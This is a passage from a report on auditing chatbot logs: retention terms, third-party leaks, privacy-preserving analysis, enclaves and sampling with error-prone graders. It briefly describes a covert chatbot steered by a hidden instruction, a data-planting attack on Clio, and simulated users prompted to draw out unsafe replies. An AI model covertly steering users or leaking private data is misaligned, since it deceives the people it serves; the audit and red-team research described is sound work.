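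The accusation of excessive redaction points to a tradeoff in any such handover, since removing more text protects users better but leaves less evidence. A neutral expert could have avoided much of this problem by searching the original chats under the judge's supervision and giving the publishers only the matches, so that neither side had to trust the other.

### What providers promise to delete

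A user who wants to limit this kind of exposure depends largely on the provider's terms. The table gives those terms for consumer chats at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of autumn 2025.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Chats the user deletes | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Kept until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Kept until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days; up to two years if flagged for breaking its rules | Gone within 30 days |
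| Google (Gemini) | Deleted after 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Removed, but chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Kept for up to 72 hours |

The 30-day retention period begins only when the user deletes something. Two of the three providers keep chats indefinitely if the user never deletes them. In 2025, Anthropic also introduced a five-year retention period for the chats of users who let it train models on them. The providers reserve the right to hold data longer where the law requires it, which is how the May 2025 order could override a user's deletion.

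Business customers get different terms. An organisation with ChatGPT Enterprise sets its own retention period. OpenAI removes API requests from its logs after 30 days, but under a zero-data-retention agreement it never stores the prompts or replies. The preservation order did not affect customers with these agreements, because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve. If a bank's chatbot runs under such an agreement, the bank holds the only log. An auditor cannot compare it with a provider's copy, so outside timestamps become more important.

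### Copies that leave the website

Providers' deletion terms do not control copies that other companies receive. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) measured what 20 popular chatbot websites sent to third parties in April 2026. The researchers opened a new account on each site, typed "pregnancy test near me" and searched the browser's traffic for the prompt, the reply, the chat's address and the user's identity, including in encoded form.

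Seventeen of the 20 sites contacted at least one third party, and 15 sent the chat's web address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media companies. An identifier can point to a conversation without revealing what the user wrote, but on some sites anyone with the address may be able to open the conversation. Three sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. The recordings also contained the user's name and email address. None of the three sites' privacy policies named Clarity, although each named other recipients.

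These leaks seem to result mostly from careless settings. Recording services copy whatever is on the screen, including chatbot conversations. Clarity would keep a copy even after the user deleted the chat. The GDPR requires a company that erases data to notify everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but a company that has overlooked the transfer will not know to do this.

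Seven of the sites offered a private mode, and the researchers found no content or identity reaching a third party when it was used. This is encouraging, but the comparison slightly favors private mode because recording began only after the private chat had opened, which left out the traffic from loading the site. The study also used one short prompt per session and could not observe what companies pass on from their own servers, so its counts are better read as a minimum.

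### Who may read what

A deployer can keep a conversation without letting everyone with an interest in it read it. It can show each reader only as much as that reader's question requires, and record every reading in the audit trail.

The person who had the conversation has the best claim to see all of it. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand a copy of their personal data, which the company must normally provide within a month. A download button is quicker, and a signed receipt kept with the download would still be good evidence after the company deleted its own copy.

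An employee handling a complaint needs to read only one conversation. The system can require a complaint number before it opens the text and a second employee's approval for wider access, and it can hide the customer's name unless it is needed. OpenAI's arrangement for the chats under the preservation order is a stricter version of this approach. For questions about all users, staff can often work from totals without opening any chats.

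A regulator should have to state its purpose, which also makes it easier to keep the request narrow. Article 21 of the EU AI Act does this by giving authorities access to the logs of high-risk systems on a reasoned request. In BankGPT's case, a regulator could ask for the mortgage chats from 10 March until the day the bank fixed the prompt, and would have no reason to see earlier chats or chats about lost cards.

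A court can compel far more than a regulator usually asks for, as the New York case shows. Judges can still let only outside lawyers and named experts read the conversations, and can order a search before a handover. In a dispute about one customer, that customer's chats and a Merkle proof are enough.

Researchers, unlike people pursuing a complaint, usually want to study many conversations. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, offers a model for giving them access. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that the data will be secure. The project must concern systemic risks,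 such as harm to elections, public health or minors, and the results must be free for anyone to read.

If the regulator in the company's home country approves the request, it sends the request to the company. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for the procedure, in effect since 29 October 2025, allow the regulator to require researchers to work inside a secure computer system and take away only their results.

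The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not fit chatbots well. The online platforms it covers spread users' posts to the public, whereas a chatbot answers one person, so the DSA's search engine category is the closest match. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. But Article 40, which gives researchers access to data, binds a service only after the Commission has designated it. Even then, researchers can study only the data the company still holds.

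### A harm that surfaces a year later

Early deletion is hardest to defend when nobody notices a harm at the time. Suppose a bank's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a day and wrongly tells one customer in 10,000 that a loan has no charge for early repayment. The error lasts for 60 days, until an unrelated update removes it. A year later, some of the 600 misinformed customers try to repay and discover the charge.

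If the bank deletes chats after 30 days and suspends deletion only when it expects a dispute, it has no chats from those 60 days. A hold that begins after the first complaint cannot recover them, just as the order against OpenAI could not recover chats that had already been deleted. If the bank keeps everything for two years, it can search the 6 million conversations from that period and write to all 600 people.

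Under the longer period, the bank holds 73 million conversations at any time instead of 3 million, so a single breach could expose about 24 times as many. Customers would bear that risk every day, including the vast majority for whom nothing went wrong.

As a compromise, the bank could delete most chats after 30 days but keep a random 1% for two years. It would then hold about 3.7 million conversations, roughly 5% of the full archive. The sample would contain about six of the 600 faulty ones, with about a one in 400 chance of containing none. Six examples are enough to confirm the error and roughly date it. With a saved copy of the model and the system prompt, the bank could rerun the question to estimate how often customers got the wrong answer. Records of prompts, versions and approvals contain little personal data about customers, so the bank can keep them for many years with almost no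 loss of privacy.

The bank cannot identify the other 594 people from the sample. Those who saved a signed copy could prove their claims, but many would not have saved one, and some would never learn that the answer had been wrong. The bank could still use its loan accounts to write to everyone who took out that type of loan during the 60 days. If a general assistant gave people bad advice about stopping a medicine, its provider would have no such list.

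Another weakness of short retention is that it benefits the company. A firm that expects its chatbot to make mistakes has a reason to delete conversations after 30 days and cite privacy as the justification. Firms should therefore not have sole control over the retention period, and deletion should stop automatically after certain events, such as a complaint, a regulator's notice, or the discovery that a prompt was in use without approval. This hold should cover the conversations of everyone who used the same version of the chatbot, because the person who complains is rarely the only one affected.

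Long retention is still the better choice for a bank's mortgage chatbot because the conversations are mostly about one subject, customers already expect a bank to keep loan papers for years, and the losses can be large and slow to appear. For general assistants and companions, whose archives would contain people's most private thoughts, short default retention with automatic holds and a small protected sample is better, even though it will sometimes leave a person who was harmed without proof.

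## Analysing conversations without exposing the people in them

Software can read a company's chats, count the ones about mortgages and report only the total, so an auditor can learn a good deal without opening a transcript. A total of 40,000 mortgage chats reveals nothing about any one customer, but a report that mentions a bankruptcy in a village of 100 people might identify someone. Developers have tried to prevent this by telling a model to leave out private details, adding random noise to the results, and running the whole analysis in a sealed-off part of a processor.

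### Clio

Anthropic published the first detailed system of this kind in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a large set of conversations into a list of topics:

1. A model answers a fixed question about each conversation, usually what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to omit private information.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
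3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes those rated 1 or 2.

Anthropic's analysts see only the descriptions and the sizes of the clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

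The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no cluster contained private information. These figures date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones used. The tests measured accuracy only for descriptions of a conversation's topic. They did not check Clio's judgements about how the chatbot behaved, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

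Clusters can reveal things that no single conversation would. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A provider's claim that it analyses chats privately may therefore apply to only some of its analyses.

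### What leaked in two tests

Descriptions can leak private details through careless design or because somebody attacks the system. Two papers from 2026 measured these risks separately.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measures leaks from a carelessly designed system. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 (96.2%) had descriptions that leaked at least one. Mehta acknowledges that quotation would be expected to cause such leaks. Clio's models are instructed to summarise instead.

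Two safeguards together brought the leaks down to zero. Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations, and deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. The zero slightly overstates the protection because the deletion rules included the patterns of the planted strings. Such rules also miss people whom the text describes without naming. The safeguards cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 lost clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they were small, and small clusters are the ones an auditor would want to see when looking for something unusual.

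Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested an attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public dataset. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data but saw only the published descriptions. A strong model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone named the right disease for 22% of targets.

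The attacker could decline to answer when the descriptions contained too little information. With the most vulnerable family of models, it answered for 65% of targets, and 98% of those answers were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, it answered for only 17%, but every answer was correct. Even a low answer rate is serious when the answers are this accurate, because the attacker can rely on them.

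Larger datasets gave better protection. In a version of the test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed through Claude models fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Clio's final privacy check gave almost no protection. Across all the models, 163 descriptions had revealed a disease. The checking model rejected none of them and gave more than half the top mark, often on the grounds that they contained no names. But someone who already knows a person can recognise them from an age, a gender and a symptom, much as reporters in 2006 identified an AOL user from a list of searches.

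Anthropic, which released data from three outside studies in August 2026, considers an attack using planted conversations impractical. It argues in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that an attacker would not know the sampling dates or the research question in advance, and that the planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and human review. Before the release, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions. It identified no one, although it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the company's threat model took too little account of planted conversations, and that outside researchers, or people they know, would learn a study's design beforehand.

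Random sampling protects any particular person well, because an attacker can expose them only if their chat is in the sample. A study that samples 1% of conversations leaves out 99 of every 100 possible targets. Sampling protects less well against someone willing to expose anybody. Anthropic is probably right about the released data, but its case depends on how much effort an attacker would make, which is hard to know.

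### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one conversation, whatever else an attacker knows or adds to the data. Suppose that the datasets $x$ and $x'$ are identical except that one of them lacks a single conversation. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

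$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely including one conversation can make any result. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is 1.11 and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 2.7. At $\varepsilon = 25$ it is 72 billion, so the limit is almost meaningless. The other value, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in 100,000.

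The simplest way to publish a count under this rule is to add random noise. Adding or removing one conversation changes the count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the scale is 10, and with Laplace noise, the usual choice, the error is 30 or less 95% of the time.

Suppose that in one week 10,000 chats concerned loans and in 3 the chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm. After noise is added to protect the users' privacy, the published number of loan chats will nearly always be between 9,970 and 10,030, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The published number of harmful chats could easily be anything from −27 to 33. It will be 3 or more half the time, but it would also be 3 or more 37% of the time if there had been no such chats. Rare harms are therefore the hardest to detect.

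A looser setting helps if the auditor can name the harm in advance. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a true count of zero would come out as 3 or more only about 2.5% of the time. A looser setting helps much less when the software has to discover the category, because the appearance of a new label reveals that somebody had such a conversation. Software therefore withholds a label until its noisy count exceeds a threshold. One standard rule gives a threshold of 11 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is one in 100,000. A label that applies to 20 conversations will then almost always appear, while one that applies to 3 will appear less than once in 10,000 attempts. In a 2026 presentation on its own system, Google gave an example in which the software reports recordings about reminders and business meetings but withholds one about an alien encounter.

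An auditor can also count over a longer period. Three harmful chats a week make 156 in a year, which a single annual count at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would clearly show, but too late to help people harmed in January. Counting more often does not avoid the limit, because each count weakens the privacy protection. Ten counts of the same conversations at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can add up to $\varepsilon = 1$. Protection is also weaker for frequent users if the guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person. Someone with 40 conversations in the data would have the equivalent of $\varepsilon = 4$, so their data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 55.

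### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues thought it difficult to give a formal privacy guarantee for free-text descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides one by giving the model that writes the descriptions only a few keywords. The software finds cluster centres with a differentially private method, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and drops the small clusters. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each description from the cluster's most frequent keywords. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model ignores its instructions, whereas Clio's protection depends on the models following theirs.

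Urania's privacy protections reduce the detail in its results. The researchers built a simplified copy of Clio, ran it and Urania on conversations from a public dataset, and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The table gives the results for Urania's standard method of choosing keywords. Each $\varepsilon$ total is the sum of the values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and building the keyword list.

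| Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Topics also found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting with noise to about 300 at the strictest. When a model compared the two systems' descriptions of the same conversation, it chose Urania's 62–70% of the time, but a model that scored the descriptions separately gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The Clio-like system filed the chat under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which would not help an auditor.

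So Urania is informative only at settings where the formal guarantee is very weak. It may still protect people fairly well in practice, since the guarantee describes the worst case. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania at $\varepsilon = 25$, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with all of them against Clio. At $\varepsilon = 50$, between 58% and 100% were right. Adding noise clearly protected people better than asking a model to look for private details, but Urania protects single conversations, not users, and Liu and colleagues regard user-level protection as an open problem.

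### Sealing the analysis inside a processor

Noise limits what a published result reveals, but someone still has to hold the conversations and run the analysis. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that runs known code on data the machine's operator cannot read. It can also prove which code ran, through a process called remote attestation. The chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash, together with a fresh random number from the verifier, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the published code.

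*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test AI models when the provider and the auditor distrust each other. The provider does not want to hand over the model's weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because the provider could train the model to pass them. Both check the enclave's code, then send it their material in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the result. A user can later ask for proof that a reply came from the model that got that score.

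The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The prototype answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 58.9% for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of that gap came from compressing the model to fit, since a compressed copy outside the enclave scored about the same as the prototype. The rate of toxic replies was also similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The enclave was much slower, at 1.8 tokens a second against 202, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12. The researchers expect processors that can also seal off a graphics chip to bring the cost down to about five times the ordinary price.

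The same design could be used for conversation logs. In BankGPT's case, the bank would load its encrypted log, and the regulator would load a grader, a model that flags conversations that appear to break a rule. The enclave would first recompute the log's Merkle root and check it against the one the bank had lodged with the regulator. It would then run the grader and release only a count, with a signed statement of which log and grader produced it. The regulator could learn, without reading any conversations, that the chatbot had recommended a mortgage in 4% of those after 10 March, and the bank would never see the grader.

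At the prototype's speed, one enclave would need more than four years and about $15,700 to process a day's 100,000 customer-service conversations, which contain roughly 270 million tokens. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would take 17 days and cost about $157. With sealed graphics chips at five times the ordinary price, processing the whole day's log would cost about $1,600, which is affordable for an occasional investigation.

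The bank and the regulator would still have to trust several parties, including the chip maker. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the chip technology and the servers. Running the audit on chips from several makers would make it harder to pass off a false result, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the data. Somebody also has to read the published code carefully. Even a sound enclave can leak hints through its timing or memory use patterns, and engineers have not solved that problem.

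Attestation also does not guarantee the quality of the analysis. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes scoring grant applications in enclaves, with a signed record that links each application to the model and scoring rules that processed it. The record would show that nobody had swapped the model or altered the application or score, but not that the score was fair. Similarly, if a regulator's grader wrongly marked one conversation in ten, the resulting count would be wrong even though its attestation was valid.

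The results that leave the enclave can also expose people. A regulator who could load any code might have it print one customer's chat. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) shows that models inside enclaves still reveal sensitive inputs through their answers. The paper's prototype trains the model to resist this, then checks for and rewords suspicious output, which reduced leaks to almost nothing in tests. For an audit, letting the enclave release only noisy counts and having both sides approve the questions would be simpler and safer.

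### The nearest thing in use

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google already uses an enclave, a language model and differential privacy to learn what people record with Recorder, its voice-recording app. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, itself inside an enclave, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A small model then assigns each transcript a topic, and the software publishes noisy totals.

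Google publishes the code, and each phone checks that a public log lists the key service and the permitted programs before it uploads anything. Outsiders can therefore verify, without Google's cooperation, that its analysts never see a transcript. They still have to assume that the chip maker is not colluding with Google, and the system does not yet protect against leaks through timing or memory patterns. It also cannot prove that Google deletes the encrypted transcripts on time. According to Google's presentation, by 2026 the system could process up to about 100,000 transcripts in one batch on ordinary processors, as many conversations as the example bank has in a day.

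As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an outside auditor using an enclave to examine a company's real chatbot logs. Schnabl and colleagues used standard tests, Duddu and He tried three sample applications, and Google analyses voice transcripts for its own purposes. All the parts exist, and the main obstacle is probably that nobody has required a company to combine them.

### Who runs the analysis

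A provider that analyses its own chats in a way that preserves privacy may protect its users very well, but the analysis is not a useful audit, because the provider decides which conversations to include, which questions to ask and what to publish. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all released studies of this kind about their chatbots.

Anthropic went further in 2026 by letting outsiders choose the questions. In a pilot that Anthropic describes as probably the first of its kind, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 real conversations. They used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Under their contracts, they could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which reviewed the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations,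 people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

This was a gain in independence, but Anthropic kept most of the controls. It chose the three groups, all of which it already knew, and paid for the analysis. Its staff ran the queries, and it used its own model, Claude, to judge the conversations. It left out business customers and had the final say over which results to share. In each study, it altered or removed 2–3% of the clusters because they described ways round its safeguards, and it told the researchers why each time.

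The privacy protections also made mistakes harder to find. The researchers could check their questions only on WildChat, where they could read the chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude's users. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted the answers. Asking what went wrong in each conversation is especially risky, because the model will find a fault even where there was none. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option and not to use open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is.

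An audit would need more than the pilot provided. The auditor would have to choose the dates, run a grader the provider had not built, and check that the log was complete. A few trusted people would also have to read a small number of transcripts, under strict rules, to find out how often the grader was wrong. Without that check, a private analysis can produce precise figures that don't measure what the auditor intended.

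### What these methods can answer

Private analysis is best at describing how a system behaves across its users, provided the behaviour is fairly common. In the earlier example of the bank chatbot that gave 600 customers false information about early repayment, an analysis at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would easily have found 600 cases in 6 million conversations, but only if somebody had asked about repayment charges. Clio usually groups chats by the task the user wanted done, so it would have put these under loans along with the chats that gave correct answers. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

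The wording of the question matters just as much when an auditor suspects a hidden instruction. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, a set of 250,000 would contain 8,500 such conversations, too many for noise to hide. But an analysis of users' requests could have missed them because the chatbot brought up the subject. A better question would have been whether the replies argued against something the user had said. The answer still wouldn't show whether a system prompt or training caused the behaviour. An enclave that runs the chatbot can help a little by proving that the system prompt in use had the same hash as the approved one, but the hash doesn't reveal what the approved prompt says.

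A court cannot use these methods to learn what one customer read, because they are designed to prevent anyone from finding out. A bank that kept only noisy totals would have had no evidence either way about the mortgage recommendation. These methods are not much better for tracing a stray text. An enclave could search a company's log for the text and reveal only whether it found a match, but it would find nothing if the company had deleted the conversation. An exact search would also fail if somebody had changed a few words.

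## Checking a sample of conversations and testing from outside

The bank's loan error affected one conversation in 10,000. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for has to read real conversations, and nobody can read all 6 million from those 60 days.

### How many conversations to read

The inspector therefore draws a review sample, the conversations selected for checking out of all those held. If the draw is random and a violation occurs with frequency $p$, the chance that one conversation is free of it is $1-p$, and the chance that all $n$ conversations in the sample are free of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, that second figure has to be 5%:

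$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The loan error occurs in one conversation in 10,000, so a random sample needs 29,956 conversations, or about 30,000, for a 95% chance of including at least one case. A violation in one conversation in 100 requires 299, and one in a million requires about 3 million. Dividing 3 by the frequency gives nearly the same answers, because ln(0.05) is about −3. The size of the archive hardly matters, so 30,000 conversations are about as good a sample of 600 million as of 6 million.

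The formula also works in reverse. An inspector who reads 30,000 conversations and finds no violation can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000, but not that it is zero.

A single example may not be enough, because a reader with no particular fault in mind can easily miss it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI, their employer, had not foreseen. They assumed the search would reliably notice a new kind only if it turned up at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, they could rule out only misbehaviour that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. The single-example formula would have given a limit of one in 230,000.

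All of this depends on a random sample from a complete list. A company that picks the sample itself can leave out the worst day. The inspector can prevent this by choosing the random numbers only after the company has given an outside party a hash of its log.

### When software does the first reading

One person would need about two working years to read 30,000 conversations of 2,000 words each, so auditors leave the first reading to a grader. Graders miss some real violations and flag some harmless conversations. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes.

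Only about 3 of the 30,000 conversations are real cases, and a specificity of 99.9% means about 30 false alarms among the other 29,997. With a sensitivity of 90%, only about one flag in twelve is genuine. An auditor who published the flagged share without checking the flags would make the problem look about eleven times as common as it is.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, also one in 10,000, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A footnote compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no error rates for the software behind the estimate, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the flagged messages are false alarms.

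A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 33 flagged conversations in an afternoon, but this won't find the violations that the grader missed. If the grader detects only one violation in five, the inspector needs five times as many conversations, or about 150,000, for the same chance of finding one.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands. In one batch of 100 multi-turn test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic pass-or-fail check failed none of the conversations. The grading model had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. However, its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand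 voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use the scores, because its designers had set it to fail a conversation only when the software hung or broke a fixed rule.

In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader classified this under brand voice too. A grader that scores one reply at a time is poorly suited to finding such faults, which are visible only across several turns.

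The researchers studied their own company's product, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But reading some of the conversations that the grader passed, an ordinary precaution, would have exposed the fault within a day. If an auditor reads 300 of these conversations and finds no violations, then violations probably make up less than 1% of all the conversations the grader passed. This check is useful for finding common faults, but a sample of 300 is far too small to reliably detect a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

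### Correcting the count

If an auditor knows how often a grader errs, arithmetic can correct the total. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of violations, $s$ the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $f$ the share of conversations flagged. Flags come from real violations that the grader caught and from harmless conversations that it wrongly marked:

$$f = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

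$$\theta = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for models that act as graders. Suppose a regulator uses a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to find mortgage recommendations in BankGPT's conversations, and it flags 13.2% of the conversations. The corrected rate is $(0.132 + 0.9 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 - 1)$, or 4%.

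The auditor estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a batch of conversations labelled by hand. Mistakes in that set carry through to the result, and a weak grader magnifies them. With both rates at 90%, the formula's denominator is 0.8. With both at 60% it is 0.2, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the correction unstable for weak graders for this reason. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the regulator's grader had flagged only 9% of conversations, the corrected rate would be −1.25%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate. A negative result means the specificity is probably wrong for these conversations.

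The formula is nearly useless for rare violations. With 33 flags among 30,000 conversations and a specificity of 99.9%, it gives a true rate of about one in 9,000, but if the specificity is really 99.89%, it gives zero. Reading the 33 flagged conversations is much easier than measuring specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, which would take nearly 400,000 hand-labelled harmless conversations.

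Another method for common violations starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. If people find violations in 5% of a random calibration set, and the grader flags 14% of that set but 13% of the whole archive, the set probably has slightly more violations than the archive as a whole. The auditor lowers the 5% by a fraction of the one-point difference, choosing the fraction that makes the estimate most precise. This avoids dividing by a small number, but it needs new human labels for every chatbot. An auditor can reuse the error rates in Rogan and Gladen's formula for another chatbot if the grader makes mistakes equally often on both, which is risky to assume if, for example, they serve customers in different languages.

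### Risky groups and repeat users

A random sample wastes most of its readers' time when violations are concentrated in a group that software can pick out. Suppose that 1% of the bank's conversations mention repaying a loan and that 90% of the errors occur there. The error rate within the group is then 0.9%, so reading 332 of its conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing an error, compared with 30,000 in a random sample of all conversations. Oversampling, which means drawing more from such a group than its share of the total, is worthwhile whenever the harm is rare and the auditor has a good idea where it occurs. Conversations about self-harm, medicines or debt are obvious candidates.

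The auditor then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the archive. Suppose conversations about repayment make up 1% of the archive, and a sample of 3,000 of them contains 27 errors, while a sample of 3,000 other conversations contains none. The estimated rate for the whole archive is 1% of 0.9%, or 0.009%. Dividing 27 by 6,000 gives 0.45%, which is 50 times too high. The second group still needs a reasonably large sample, because finding no errors in 3,000 conversations is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.1%, and that group is 99 times as large as the first. Undetected errors there could outnumber the errors in repayment conversations by ten to one.

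Companies' own safety tests often use only hard cases, with no weighting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. They may not even show whether a new model is better. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by at least half between one GPT-5 model and the next. Hard cases predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of them, about what chance would give. The researchers also took ordinary past conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13. The gap is large, though the cases are few and all come from one company.

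An auditor learns less from several conversations with one person than from the same number with different people. One person tends to ask similar questions in a similar way, and a product with a memory may repeat the same mistake from chat to chat. If every user has ten conversations and one user in 10,000 gets the violation in all ten, the rate is still one conversation in 10,000. But an auditor who reads all ten conversations of 3,000 users has a 26% chance of seeing a violation, compared with 95% for 30,000 conversations with different users, because the sample contains only 3,000 independent cases.

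Drawing one conversation per user avoids this, but it gives light and heavy users equal weight, so the result describes users rather than conversations. Alternatively, the auditor can keep every conversation and widen the margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a method that would transfer easily. It compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, and reviews of the same paper resemble one another much as one user's chats do. A computer draws 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected rate with slightly varied values for the grader's errors. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the margin of error. For chatbots, the computer would draw users instead of papers.

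### Invented users

An auditor without access to logs has to create conversations. The Dutch data protection authority did this with its voter profiles, but each conversation was a request for a single recommendation. In newer audits, one model plays a user over many turns and a second model grades the chatbot's replies.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, used this approach for mental health. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a false belief, or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting profiles was used in three conversations with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025, for a total of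 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The model playing the user was told to stay in character and draw out unsafe behaviour. The grader scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

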